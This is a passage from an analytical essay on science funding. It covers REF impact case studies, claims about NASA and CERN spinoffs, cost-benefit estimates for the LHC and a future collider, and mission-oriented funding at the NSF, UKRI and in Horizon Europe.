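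The findings about style are more troubling. High-scoring cases made more explicit causal connections, expressed less uncertainty and often simplified how research had led to impact. In two of the four main panels, they were also easier to read. A department may write a clear causal story because its research had a clear effect, so these differences do not prove that panels rewarded the writing itself. Giving different panels a confident or a cautious version of the same case could test this. If style matters, basic research is at a disadvantage, because an honest account of its effects usually includes long delays, luck and many other contributors. Linguists who examined the 2021 cases found more hyperbole in those from less applied subjects, which is consistent with departments trying to compensate for that disadvantage.

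### What the grades leave out

The REF team tells universities to choose their strongest examples and does not expect these examples to represent a department's research as a whole. The grades therefore show how good a department's best results are, but not how often it gets them. If one department of 50 researchers has had four outstanding successes in the period and another of the same size has had 20, both can earn full marks, because each must submit four cases.

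Defenders can reasonably argue that the cases are a fair way to allocate money, since every department chooses its best cases under the same rules and the purpose is to compare departments, not to estimate the average return on research. But the cases don't prove that the whole £2 billion is well spent. In 2021 universities submitted about one case for every 11 researchers, and the cases don't cover what the other research achieved. The Golden Goose Award has the same limitation.

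Several universities may also claim the same impact if each made a distinct and material contribution. If five of them helped to develop a vaccine, all five can claim every life it saved, and anyone who adds up the cases will count those lives five times. This matters less for grading, since each university may have been essential and nobody can divide the credit precisely.

Panels have little way to check what would have happened without the research. They judge a case from its text and do not follow its links, and the corroborating sources are there for audits. A company can confirm that it used an algorithm, but it often won't know what it would have used instead. Even so, a case study is a stricter test than counting patents that cite a paper, because the university has to explain how its research led to the change and name someone who could contradict it.

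### The rules for 2029

Lord Vallance, the science minister, paused work on the next exercise in September 2025. NCCPE (2026) attributes the pause to a wish to align the REF with government priorities and to worries about bureaucracy, especially in a planned assessment of research culture. The REF 2029 restart, announced in December, kept impact at 25 percent of the grade, with 55 percent for publications and other outputs and 20 percent for a revised assessment of the research environment.

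Departments with fewer than ten researchers may now submit one case study instead of two, and the research behind a case study no longer has to be rated at least two stars. Cross says in *Clear and collaborative REF 2029* that these changes will help universities of all sizes to show impact, including the impact of local work. The two-star threshold kept out some useful local research and took time to check, but it also meant that a case study linked a public benefit to research of some academic quality. Without it, high impact grades will be weaker evidence that good science is useful.

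The final guidance came out on 11 November 2026 and kept these rules. Roberts (2026) reports in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* that universities will use a shorter template and no longer have to flag cases that continue from earlier rounds. REF 2029 (2026) also dropped a plan to let institutions submitting in only one subject write a combined statement about their research environment. Universities must submit by 24 November 2028, and the results are due in December 2029.

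### Does the REF change what people study?

The people who run the REF accept that it "inevitably drives behaviour" because money depends on it (Corradi, Emmett and Piotrowski, 2026, *REF 2029 Town Hall*). The funding bodies want this to some extent, since one of their aims is to encourage research with tangible benefits. The danger for basic research is that departments may prefer to hire and promote people whose work will make a good case study within 20 years.

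Departments need so few case studies that most researchers face little pressure to show impact. A mathematics department with 39 researchers needs only three. If two people contribute to each, the other 33 can work on whatever they like without affecting the impact grade, and their best papers will still raise the publications grade, which counts for more of the total. A head of department could reasonably rely on a few applied mathematicians for the case studies and leave everyone else alone.

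Small departments depend more on each case study. One with nine researchers submits about 22 publications, each worth roughly 2.5 percent of its overall grade, while a single case study is worth 25 percent. One researcher's case study can therefore count as much as ten papers. The department can submit two cases to spread the risk, but it has to find a second. If it submits only one, anyone can see that case's grade from the published results and look up who did the research. The REF team advises small departments to consider how this could affect the researchers involved, and encourages most of them to submit two.

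## Do spinoffs justify space programmes and particle colliders?

Advocates of space programmes and particle colliders also tell impact stories, mostly about spinoffs. A spinoff is a useful product or technique that comes out of a project with another purpose. NASA has published a magazine of them every year since 1976. According to NASA's *Spinoff Frequently Asked Questions*, the reports that preceded it were popular with Congress.

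For spinoffs to justify a project, four things have to be true:

1. The product really came from the project.
2. Without the project, the product would never have appeared, or would have appeared much later.
3. The spinoffs are together worth a large part of what the project cost.
4. The government could not have got them more cheaply by paying for them directly.

Suppose a Moon programme costs $100 billion and produces a new material worth $10 billion. If a chemical company would have developed the same material two years later, the programme has only brought the benefits forward by two years. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that is worth about $0.9 billion, or less than 1 percent of the programme's cost.

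### Tang, Teflon and computer chips

The best-known spinoff claims, that NASA invented Tang, Teflon and Velcro, are false, as NASA itself points out. General Foods developed Tang, a powdered drink, in 1957, the year before NASA was founded. DuPont invented Teflon in 1938, and Velcro is a Swiss invention from the 1940s. NASA used all three and made them famous. It also says it did not invent barcodes, smoke detectors or cordless power tools.

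Memory foam did come from a NASA contract in the 1970s, but the aim was to give airline pilots and passengers better seats, so it is a by-product of aviation research rather than space exploration.

NASA's role in integrated circuits, the chips inside computers, is a more important case, and the usual claim is partly true. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, who worked for rival private companies, invented the circuits (Sun Journal, 2007). The government provided a market. According to *Economic Impact of Large Public Programs*, a 1976 study of NASA and similar programmes, space and defence agencies bought every integrated circuit sold in 1962, at an average price of about $50. By 1968 they bought 37 percent of a much larger output, and the average price had fallen to $2.33.

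Early customers mattered because manufacturers learned to make components more cheaply by producing them. Semiconductor firms estimated that the cost of a new component fell by 20 to 30 percent each time their total past output doubled. At 25 percent per doubling, ten doublings reduce the cost to about 6 percent of its original level. Space and defence agencies cared more about reliability than price, so they were willing to buy expensive early chips that other customers would not.

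But chips were first used in the Minuteman missile and several Navy programmes, and the sales figures combine NASA's purchases with the military's. Without the Moon landings, chips would still have had an early market, although a smaller one. The government had also spent about $66 million between 1955 and 1961 on direct support for semiconductor research and better production methods. If its goal had been better electronics, it could have spent more on such support.

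Communications satellites are a stronger example of NASA's economic value, but they are not a spinoff, because NASA set out to develop them. The yearly cost of a satellite circuit fell from $25,000 in 1965 to $719 in 1971, which is a good argument for funding useful technology directly.

### The World Wide Web and medical scanners

Particle physicists have a sounder claim to the World Wide Web than the space programme has to Tang. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the Web in 1989 while working at CERN, as a way for scientists to share information. In *Next Steps*, a talk to fellow particle physicists, Quigg (2001) called the Web an "unprogrammed dividend" of a tiny part of the world's spending on their field and told them not to be timid about such benefits.

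It is harder to know what would have happened without CERN. Programmers had worked on linked documents for decades, and the University of Minnesota released Gopher, a rival system for finding documents on the internet, in 1991. Something like the Web would probably have appeared within a few years, though a company might have owned it and charged for its use. But if the Web is worth €100 billion a year to the world, getting it even one year earlier was worth several times the cost of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

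The Web is probably the strongest single example in favour of spinoffs, but it is little help in judging the next collider. Berners-Lee was solving a problem that any large international organisation with many computers would have, and his solution did not depend on colliding particles. The Web also predates the LHC's construction, so it is not one of that machine's benefits. And as with a Golden Goose winner, we cannot infer from the Web how often such successes occur.

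Physicists also say that accelerator magnets made medical scanners possible, which is partly true. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) grew out of work on the magnetic properties of atomic nuclei, which did not require a large accelerator. But most MRI scanners use magnets wound from superconducting wire, which carries current without resistance. Fermilab needed a great deal of this wire for the Tevatron, an accelerator it completed in 1983, and its orders helped manufacturers learn to produce the wire reliably in bulk, much as military orders had helped chip makers. Hospitals would eventually have become a large market for the wire anyway, so the main benefit was having good scanners sooner.

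### How much did NASA return?

NASA's own staff gave similar answers about timing. In 1972 the Denver Research Institute asked outside experts to name the main advances in twelve technical fields, then asked NASA's technical staff what the agency had contributed to them. The staff listed 366 contributions, 78 percent of which would eventually have happened without the space programme, according to *Economic Impact of Large Public Programs*. NASA's staff had no obvious reason to play down their own importance, so this is good evidence that NASA mostly made technology arrive earlier.

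*Quantifying the Benefits to the National Economy from Secondary Applications* (1976), by the consultancy Mathematica, estimated the value of NASA's contribution to four technologies at about $7 billion, including $5.1 billion for integrated circuits. Its analysts asked experts outside NASA how much the agency had speeded up each technology, and counted only the value of having it sooner. They had deliberately chosen cases where they expected large benefits, and they warned against inferring NASA's total from these four.

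An earlier version of their estimate came to about 6 percent of everything NASA had spent on research and development since 1958. NASA would have needed about 17 such groups of four technologies to recover its costs from spinoffs alone. It had hundreds of smaller spinoffs, but most of the $7 billion came from the integrated circuit, and few others can have been as valuable.

Other firms reported much higher returns by studying the economy as a whole. Hertzfeld reviewed these studies in the mid-1980s in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*. The Midwest Research Institute had estimated in 1971 that the $29 billion NASA spent between 1959 and 1969 would return $207 billion by 1987, or about 7 to 1. But its researchers calculated the return on all American research and development, public and private, and assumed that NASA's share did equally well, so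 their estimate is not evidence of NASA's own return.

Chase Econometrics, a forecasting company working for NASA, tried to isolate the agency's effect on the economy. Evans (1976), in *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending*, compared productivity growth between 1960 and 1974 with NASA's research spending, other research spending, the mix of industries and how much of the economy's capacity was in use. He estimated that NASA's research earned a return of 43 percent a year. He also calculated that an extra $1 billion a year for NASA from 1975 would make national output $23 billion higher by 1984.

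Fifteen years of data is very little for separating four influences. Hertzfeld also reports that the company tried about 60 versions of the equation and kept the one it thought best. If NASA's research had no effect, and each of 60 independent tests had a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding one, the chance of at least one such error would be about 95 percent. The 60 versions overlapped, so the real chance was lower, but choosing among them still makes the result much less convincing.

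The chosen equation also implied that a dollar of NASA research raised productivity growth nearly six times as much as a dollar of other research. That is hard to believe, because NASA spent most of its budget on designing and building spacecraft.

GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) that Chase's study was useful as exploratory research but had not convincingly proved that the benefits were as large as Chase stated. In 1980 Chase repeated the work at NASA's request with more years of data and more careful measurements, and could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also looked for an effect in 52 industries. It found a positive effect in 3, a negative effect in 33 and no clear effect in the other 16.

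As Hertzfeld points out, these failures do not show that NASA's research earned nothing. Spending on it was about a quarter of 1 percent of the economy, less than the error in measuring the economy's size, so even a good return would have been hard to detect. Fieldhouse and Mertens's more recent estimates do not isolate NASA's effect either. Even a reliable estimate of NASA's return would be a poor guide to the return on basic research, which the agency estimated took only about 9 percent of its budget.

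Hertzfeld also describes a 1977 study in which the consultancy Mathtech examined nine successful NASA innovations and found benefits ranging from 3 times the cost, for research on how trains behave on their tracks, to 340 times, for zinc-rich coatings. Mathtech counted only the cost of adapting each technology and passing it on. This is a fair way to judge NASA's technology transfer office, because NASA would have paid for the original research anyway. But the ratios can't justify the original research, because they leave out its cost.

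### The accounts of the Large Hadron Collider

In *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016) made a much more careful attempt to add up the benefits of a big project. They estimated the LHC's costs and benefits from 1993 to 2025, discounting at 3 percent a year. They assigned no value to future uses of its discoveries, because nobody can predict them. They put the cost at €13.5 billion and expected the benefits to exceed it by about €2.9 billion.

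| Benefit | Estimate | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher earnings of students and young researchers | €5.5 billion | 41% |
| Free software | €3.3 billion | 24% |
| Extra profits of suppliers | €2.0 billion | 15% |
| Use of the results by other scientists | €0.3 billion | 2% |
| Public interest and existence value | €5.4 billion | 40% |

The last row is the total minus the other rows. It covers visits, websites, media coverage and existence value. Without it, the LHC would have lost about €2.5 billion, so practical by-products alone do not cover the cost, even on the analysts' own figures.

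They also reported a probability of about 90 percent that the benefits exceed the costs. To get this number, they gave each of 19 uncertain quantities a range of possible values, had a computer pick a value for each at random, and calculated the net benefit. They repeated this 10,000 times, and about 90 percent of the results were positive. The figure reflects uncertainty within the ranges they chose, but not the chance that a range, or the method behind it, is wrong.

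The estimate of the largest practical benefit, higher pay for people trained at the LHC, relies on self-reports. Florio and colleagues surveyed 384 current and former students and young researchers. Those who had found jobs thought their LHC experience had raised their salaries by 9.3 percent on average. Florio's team added 2.5 percentage points because some had moved into better-paid industries, and applied the total of 11.8 percent to 40-year careers. The benefit averages roughly €150,000 for each of about 36,800 people trained.

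CERN attracts able and ambitious people, who would probably have earned more than their peers even if they had never worked there. Florio and colleagues acknowledge that they would ideally have compared LHC trainees with similar people who had not worked on the LHC, but too few trainees had finished long enough ago. If the training actually raised earnings by less than about 5.6 percent, the LHC's expected net benefit would disappear.

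The software estimate is weaker still. Most of it comes from GEANT4, a program that simulates how particles pass through matter, which hospitals and space agencies also use. It had cost about €35 million to produce by 2013. Florio and colleagues estimated its value at €2.8 billion, based on what about fifty research centres, space agencies and firms would each have had to spend to develop a similar tool. But without GEANT4, these organisations would hardly have written fifty separate versions. They could have shared the cost of one, bought something worse or done without. The GEANT4 estimate is almost as large as the LHC's whole net benefit, so a more realistic value would leave the project close to breaking even.

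The accounts also leave out the salaries of the scientists who did the research. Florio and colleagues assume that the scientists' papers are worth what they cost to write, so the cost and the benefit cancel out. The same assumption would justify the salaries of any group of scientists, so the analysis cannot show whether the physics was worth doing.

These weaknesses all favour the LHC, but leaving out future uses of its discoveries counts against it. One important use could outweigh all the errors, although it would be a benefit of the physics itself, not a spinoff.

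### What do CERN's suppliers gain?

A firm that builds an unusually precise magnet for CERN may learn skills that help it win other customers. The evidence comes mainly from surveys in which suppliers estimated these gains themselves. Two of the CERN surveys that Florio and colleagues list, from 1975 and 1984, found about €3 of extra sales or savings for each €1 of orders. A third, from 1982, found only €1.20. Surveys of the European Space Agency's suppliers produced ratios between 1.5 and 4.5.

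Extra sales overstate the net gain to society, because the firm has to use labour and materials to make what it sells. A ratio of 3 is therefore not a threefold return. Florio and colleagues count only the extra profit, which they put at about 13 percent of sales. They also apply the ratio only to high-technology orders. Each euro of those orders then brings about 39 cents of benefit, or 16 cents if the lowest of the three survey estimates is right.

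Hertzfeld describes one of the European Space Agency surveys, in which researchers interviewed more than 80 percent of the agency's main contractors. New technology accounted for only about 22 percent of the gains the firms reported. The largest share, about 35 percent, came from having a more skilled workforce and keeping it together, and roughly two thirds of all the gains appeared in the firms' work outside space. This makes it plausible that firms learn lasting skills from difficult contracts.

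The surveys cannot show how well the same firms would have done without the contracts. CERN and the space agencies look for technically strong suppliers, and strong firms tend to grow anyway. Suppliers also have reason to speak well of a customer that may order again. A better test would compare firms that narrowly won a contract with those that narrowly lost.

### The next collider

CERN wants to build the Future Circular Collider, a much larger successor to the LHC that would cost about €16 billion. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported in October that CERN faced difficult negotiations over the money. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, considers the scientific case settled but the funding unsettled. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, also thinks the scientific case is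 clear but construction is "far from guaranteed". Germany, CERN's largest contributor, had objected to the cost in 2024.

A scientific case that satisfies particle physicists meets Weinberg's internal criteria but doesn't settle whether the money would do more good in another field. Supporters try to answer part of that question with economics. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) contains a cost-benefit analysis of the first stage, which would collide electrons with their antiparticles. In its middle scenario, the benefits exceed the costs of designing, building and running the collider. *Early-Career Researchers' Perspective on Future Colliders* (2024) cites a model in which measurable benefits exceed costs by 35 percent.

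The feasibility analysis draws on earlier studies of the LHC, so it probably shares some of their weaknesses, especially in valuing training. It also values the tunnel and other infrastructure at about 2.5 billion Swiss francs, as a "gift" to a second collider that would later use them. Most of that value disappears if nobody builds the second collider.

The young physicists also write that each euro spent would produce up to three euros of economic value for industry and suppliers. This looks very much like the ratio from the older supplier surveys, which measured extra sales. If it is that ratio, the true gain is much smaller. Even a reliable surplus of 35 percent would show only that the collider is better than not spending the money, not that it is better than other research that also trains people and gives firms difficult work.

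### Spinoffs as a discount

Defenders can reasonably reply that nobody can commission an unforeseen invention directly, and that people learn things from a demanding project that they would not learn in a classroom. But other demanding projects, such as building a fusion reactor, would also train engineers and test suppliers. So spinoffs are a reason to attempt some hard technical project, but only a weak reason to choose a collider.

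Spinoffs are even less useful for justifying cheap research. Most of the LHC's practical by-products came from building a complicated machine and employing thousands of people to work on it. A number theorist has no suppliers and trains few students, so a government that chose research for its spinoffs would favour expensive projects over cheap ones, regardless of what anyone discovered.

Spinoffs can still reduce the net price of a project that is worth doing for another reason. Without GEANT4, public interest and existence value, the benefits that Florio and colleagues estimate come to about €8.2 billion, or 61 percent of the LHC's cost. To cover the rest of the cost, public interest and the discoveries themselves have to be worth €5.3 billion. That is about €11 for each adult in CERN's member states, somewhat more than the average of €7.70 that European students told Catalano and colleagues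 they would pay.

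## Should funders set missions instead of following scientists' curiosity?

A government that wants better magnets or medical scanners can pay for them directly instead of waiting for them to emerge as by-products of a collider. In mission-oriented research, a funder applies the same idea to whole programmes by organising them around a practical or social goal. Many physicists and astronomers fear that these programmes will take money from research whose only goal is knowledge, and the British and American budgets of 2026 gave them some reason for this fear.

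### Three meanings of "mission"

The Apollo programme had one technical target, to land a man on the Moon and bring him back before 1970. Its only customer was NASA, which decided what it needed, paid for it and used it. The NIH and the Department of Defense have missions in a looser sense. They serve permanent purposes, health and defence, and fund a good deal of basic research. The newest kind of mission is a broad social challenge, such as making cities carbon neutral. A government can set the target and the date, but success depends on millions of landlords, drivers and companies who don't work for it.

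Evidence about one kind of mission is a poor guide to others. For example, the finding that patents cite the NIH's basic grants as often as its applied ones is a reason to give scientists freedom inside a health agency, but it isn't evidence about whether a research ministry can get a city off fossil fuels.

### Mazzucato's case

The economist Mariana Mazzucato did much to revive interest in missions. The market-failure argument gives governments a reason to spend more on research, but no guidance about which problems to work on. Mazzucato wants governments to choose a direction, then use grants, purchases and regulation to draw firms and researchers towards it. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she argued that governments have often created markets as well as correcting their failures. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which relies on the internet, satellite positioning and other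 technologies that public agencies funded.

In a 2018 report for the European Commission, she proposed that a good mission should:

- be bold and matter to many people
- have a clear target, with a measure and a deadline
- be ambitious but realistic
- involve several disciplines, industries and kinds of organisation
- leave room for many competing solutions

"Fight climate change" fails the second test, but one of her examples, "100 carbon-neutral cities by 2030", passes. The last test partly addresses the complaint that officials are bad at picking winners, because officials would pick only the problem.

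The iPhone supports this plan less than it seems to, because no government set out to build a smartphone. The Pentagon paid for satellite positioning and computer networks for its own reasons, and Apple combined them with many other technologies decades later. This is an argument for standing agencies with large research budgets, but for taxpayers the phone was closer to a spinoff than to a completed mission.

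### Why Apollo is a poor model

Richard Nelson, who had helped develop the market-failure argument, asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a country that could put people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its inner cities. Part of his answer was political, in that a Moon landing threatened few people's interests, whereas almost any change to schools or housing threatens somebody's. The other part was that people understood rockets much better than teaching. Engineers knew the physics and could test an engine, but a teaching method that succeeds in one classroom may fail in the next. When Nelson returned to the question in 2011, he particularly emphasized this unevenness in what people know how to do.

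Dominique Foray, David Mowery and Nelson applied the point to climate change in *Public R&D and Social Challenges* (2012), responding to politicians who had called for a new Apollo programme or Manhattan Project to develop clean energy. They argued that each of those projects had a single government customer who cared much more about performance than price, whereas clean energy has to attract buyers in many countries who already have something cheaper. Few households would buy a heat pump that cost ten times as much as a boiler. The three researchers thought public research in agriculture and medicine offered better lessons, because it had supported many groups at once and worked closely with users.

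Mazzucato accepts that social problems are harder than Apollo and need changes in regulation and behaviour as well as technology, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether governments can manage them. The economists Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula doubt that they can. Their collection *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024) argues that officials lack the information to steer whole industries, that companies will lobby for the money, and that advocates rely on famous successes without asking what else the money could have done. The first two objections count more against subsidies to companies than against research grants. The third is fair, but it applies equally to defenders of curiosity-driven research who rely on lists of lucky discoveries.

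### From wartime laboratories to climate-neutral cities

Some of the best evidence for missions comes from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Vannevar Bush ran during the Second World War. The office spent more than $500 million on over 2,000 contracts, for work on radar, penicillin and much else. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat used the patents from these contracts to compare technologies and places that had received a lot of wartime money with those that had received little. For instance, they tested whether electronics later grew faster in counties where the office had funded many electronics inventions than it did elsewhere, and faster than other technologies in the same counties. The funded clusters pulled ahead in patents and kept their lead until at least the 1970s. They also gained high-technology firms and jobs.

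This is strong evidence that a large applied programme can have lasting effects well beyond its original purpose, but it doesn't show that missions work better than curiosity. Gross and Sampat compared more money with less, and the same sum in grants for research that scientists chose themselves might also have created clusters. The wartime office also drew on decades of earlier physics and chemistry, as Bush stressed. And a war gives everyone the same urgent goal, which peacetime missions rarely have.

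The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, has tried since 1958 to keep some of that urgency in peacetime. It hires programme managers for a few years at a time. Each manager picks a technical problem, recruits teams to attack it from different directions, sets milestones and stops projects that miss them. At the NSF, scientists usually propose the question, a panel scores it, and the winner works largely unsupervised until the grant ends. A DARPA manager can back an idea that a panel would reject, so DARPA's system depends heavily on hiring good managers. It also suits only problems on which a few years' work can show visible progress, unlike proving a theorem, which has no obvious milestones.

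Other governments have copied the model, with mixed results so far. Anna Goldstein and colleagues reported in *Nature Energy* in 2020 that start-ups backed by ARPA-E, the American version for energy, filed patents at about twice the rate of other clean-technology start-ups but had no clear advantage in business. That fits the warning from Foray and his co-authors, since the agency could fund inventions but not make anyone buy them. Britain is nevertheless expanding its own version, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose budget will rise from £220 million a year to £400 million by 2029–30, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI's annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade*.

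The largest trial of Mazzucato's own approach began in 2021, when the European Commission launched five missions within Horizon Europe, its main research programme. They cover cancer, adapting to climate change, oceans and rivers, soil, and climate-neutral cities. The Commission set aside about €1.9 billion for the first three years. When it reviewed the missions in 2023, it kept all five but concluded that they needed more political support and more money from outside the research budget. They were almost certain to need both, because a research programme can pay for trials of electric buses but not for replacing all of Europe's buses.

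The cities mission also shows how hard it is to judge progress before the deadline. The Commission gives a "label" to cities whose plans for climate neutrality it approves, and it awarded the first ten in October 2023. Because the label is based on a city's plan, it doesn't measure whether emissions have fallen. Even if emissions fall by 2030, evaluators will have to separate the mission's effect from those of carbon prices, cheaper solar panels and national laws.

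In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €175 billion programme for 2028 to 2034, with a new list of "moonshots" that includes fusion power and quantum computing. These goals resemble Apollo much more than healthy soil does, and engineers will be able to tell whether a fusion reactor works.

### Who paid for the NSF's technology directorate?

Curiosity-driven researchers would not worry much about missions that came with their own money. In 2022 Congress promised such money to the NSF, which had just opened a Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) to turn research into useful technology. The CHIPS and Science Act authorised $20 billion for TIP over five years and $61 billion for the rest of the agency. For 2026 the act authorised $17.8 billion for the whole NSF, but Congress provided only $8.75 billion.

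Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compared the NSF's research account in 2024 and 2026. The total was $7,176.5 million in both years, but the TIP directorate grew 46 percent, from $618 million to $901 million, while the six older research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16 percent. Social science lost 40 percent, biology 27 percent, geoscience 22 percent and engineering 17 percent. Congress had told the agency not to cut any directorate by more than 5 percent from its 2024 level, but all six fell by more than that.

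Widder's title calls TIP a "subtraction", but his figures support only part of that claim. TIP gained $283 million, about a third of what the older directorates lost. Most of the rest went to polar research, administration and a budget line for activities that cross several fields. The size of TIP's gain also depends on the starting year. TIP had about $880 million in 2023 and took the deepest cut in 2024, so its 2026 budget was only about 2 percent above its earlier peak. Figures from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, which use a different measure, show TIP falling by 23 percent in 2025. Mathematics and physical sciences also fell, by 6.5 percent, and engineering by 8.7 percent, so in that year, at least, the older fields did not gain from TIP's loss.

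The shift is clearer over a longer period. By the NSF's comparable figures, TIP's budget has risen 144 percent since 2021, while the six older directorates have lost 17 percent before inflation. TIP may have helped the agency win money it would not otherwise have had. In 2023 Congress gave the NSF roughly $1 billion more, and about half of it went to TIP. Nobody knows how much Congress would have given without the new directorate. But once the total stops growing, as it had by 2026, any money added to a mission has to come from something else.

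The most direct evidence of displacement came in June 2026, when Eos' *NSF cuts hundreds of science program budgets* described reductions of up to 30 percent in core programmes. Staff suspected that the money was going to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion TIP initiative that had no funds in the 2026 budget and pays teams under milestone-based contracts instead of ordinary grants. *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, published in higheredscience, quoted a memo to managers in one mathematics and physical sciences unit, according to which the unit's budget of about $260 million would fall by 30 percent. The NSF declined to comment, so the link to X-Labs is unconfirmed, although the timing makes it plausible.

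The White House was at least open about its preferences in its 2026 request, where it named TIP as one of three priorities, alongside AI and quantum information science (Congressional Research Service, 2026). But its 2027 request would cut TIP by 43 percent, mathematics and physical sciences by 67 percent, and engineering by 75 percent, according to AIP. A preference for missions over curiosity is unlikely to explain, alone, why engineering would be cut most.

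### Britain's buckets

UKRI, which oversees Britain's research councils, now divides its budget into four "buckets", so that anyone can see how much goes to curiosity-driven research. UKRI plans to spend £38.6 billion over four years:

| Bucket (£ million) | 2026–27 | 2029–30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | 3,653 | 3,638 | −0.4% |
| Government and social priorities | 1,924 | 2,176 | +13% |
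| Innovative companies | 1,638 | 1,945 | +19% |
| Shared facilities, skills and other support | 2,004 | 2,227 | +11% |
| Total | 9,220 | 9,986 | +8% |

The second bucket includes £500 million for a "Missions Accelerator", whose annual funding will grow from £50 million in its first year to £200 million in its last.

In *Ian Chapman maps the changes to UKRI's budget between 2026 and 2030*, Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, says that curiosity-driven research is protected. He points to grants for projects that researchers propose themselves, which rose from £737 million to £815 million in the first year. They will reach £866 million by 2029–30, which just about keeps up with the Treasury's inflation assumption of 1.88 percent a year. On the same assumption, the whole bucket for curiosity-driven research loses about 6 percent of its purchasing power in three years. Some of that loss is only relabelling,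 because UKRI is moving some university funding to other buckets in 2027.

The buckets are also less informative than they seem. UKRI assigns each funding scheme entirely to the bucket where it thinks the scheme makes the most difference. One molecular biology laboratory, for example, counts entirely as curiosity-driven, although some of its work is use-inspired or applied. UKRI also warns that the new figures are not directly comparable with earlier budgets. So although the buckets make curiosity-driven spending visible, it is hard to check whether the reform reduced it.

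### Why are physics and astronomy losing money?

The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), part of UKRI, funds particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics and runs large laboratories that other sciences use. On 28 January 2026 its head, Michele Dougherty, warned physicists that their programme would probably have to shrink to around 70 percent of its 2024–25 level. In her letter (Dougherty 2026, *STFC*), she asked each project how it would cope with cuts of 20, 40 and 60 percent, and described a shift across UKRI towards "more applied and targeted research".

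In Times Higher Education's *'Devastating' cuts to UK physics and astronomy budgets condemned* (2026), Alicia Greated of the Campaign for Science and Engineering asked how the cuts could be consistent with a promise to protect curiosity-led research. A UKRI spokesperson answered that such research would still make up "around 50 per cent" of its funding and that the promise did not rule out changes within a particular council. In the published budget, the share is 38 percent over the four years, and it reaches about half only if the fourth bucket is left out.

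UKRI's main explanation is cost. In UKRI's *Open letter to research and innovation community July 2026* (2026), Chapman wrote that the STFC's core budget "has not been cut", rising from £835 million in 2025–26 to £842 million in 2029–30. But energy and labour had become more expensive, exchange rates had moved unfavourably, and the council had taken on more activities than it could afford. The Royal Astronomical Society (2026) reported a gap of £162 million by the end of the period. Britain pays for its share of CERN, near Geneva, whatever the pound is worth, and the Society noted that movements in the Swiss franc alone could change costs by £15 million.

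These pressures are real, and missions did not cause them. However, the budget looks flat partly because of the starting year. UKRI's tables list the STFC's core figure as £910 million in 2024–25, but the figures for that year and earlier show what the council spent rather than what UKRI first allotted it.

The final decisions in July were milder for physicists than the January letter had suggested. The science budget for particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics will fall by 2.7 percent in cash over four years, or nearly 10 percent after the inflation the Treasury assumes. The large shared facilities, where chemists, biologists and engineers also do experiments, will lose 15 percent, so the cuts affect practical work as well as curiosity-driven research. The cost of international subscriptions will rise by 19 percent, but mostly because payments in the starting year were unusually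 low. Measured from the year before, the rise is about 4 percent.

Particle physicists think the headline leaves out important details. In *Updates on PPAN Prioritisation*, Costanzo, Flaecher and colleagues (2026) estimate a real fall of about 20 percent since 2021. They note that protecting the number of postdoctoral researchers means cutting projects by about 10 percent, and that separate cuts to new infrastructure are worth about another 10 percent of the programme. Their claim that 2025–26 was a historic low can be true only after adjusting for inflation, because the programme cost more in cash that year than in 2021–22.

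The losses are easier to see in particular projects. Banks reports in *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts* that Britain will not pay for the next upgrade of LHCb, a CERN experiment in which it is the largest partner. It will also stop funding e-MERLIN, a network of seven radio telescopes that includes the Lovell Telescope at Jodrell Bank. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, objected that this would save only "a tiny fraction" of the science budget. She is right, because the network costs £2.8 million a year, but supporters of almost any single project could say the same.

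In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to find a way to save Jodrell Bank. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026), in *A Reprieve for Jodrell Bank?*, warned that if the total budget stayed the same, the rescue would take money from equally good projects with less famous telescopes. Defenders of the Haldane principle want experts to make this kind of choice. Times Higher Education's *Manchester seeks alternative Jodrell funds despite Burnham pledge* (2026) reported that in October the University of Manchester was still looking for other money. The government's Budget that month included no rescue, but it did announce that UKRI would concentrate £1 billion on "big bets" in regional clusters, probably by rearranging the second and third buckets, according to Coe (2026), in *The Budget*.

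Missions did not raise the STFC's costs, but they affected who had to absorb them. By 2029–30 the buckets for government priorities and companies will together receive £559 million a year more than in 2026–27. UKRI could have covered the whole £162 million gap with less than a third of that increase. Instead it is giving the STFC £135 million in temporary support over three years, partly by asking other councils to delay their own work, and after that the STFC has to live within its budget. UKRI may have had good reasons for this choice, since a council that takes on too much should not expect others to pay indefinitely. But the pressure on the STFC's budget results from that choice as well as from rising costs.

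### What a mission can justify

Setting a mission works better than following scientists' curiosity when people agree on the goal, can tell whether they have reached it, and already understand enough to make a serious attempt. It also helps if the funder will use the result itself or can get others to use it. Radar in 1940 met all these conditions. A vaccine against a new virus often does too, because governments can buy it for everyone. In such cases, it makes little sense to wait for curious scientists to take up the problem, and funders can pay for any missing basic research as part of the mission.

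A cancer programme can justify studying how cells divide, but it would need a very long chain of reasons to justify number theory. It would be reasoning like the Pentagon official who could connect almost anything to a military function in three steps. A government that paid only for research that served its missions would lose most of the work that nobody yet knows how to connect to one, and future missions might suffer as well. Costanzo and colleagues warn, more practically, that physicists can compete for money from the priorities bucket only if their laboratories and technical staff still exist.

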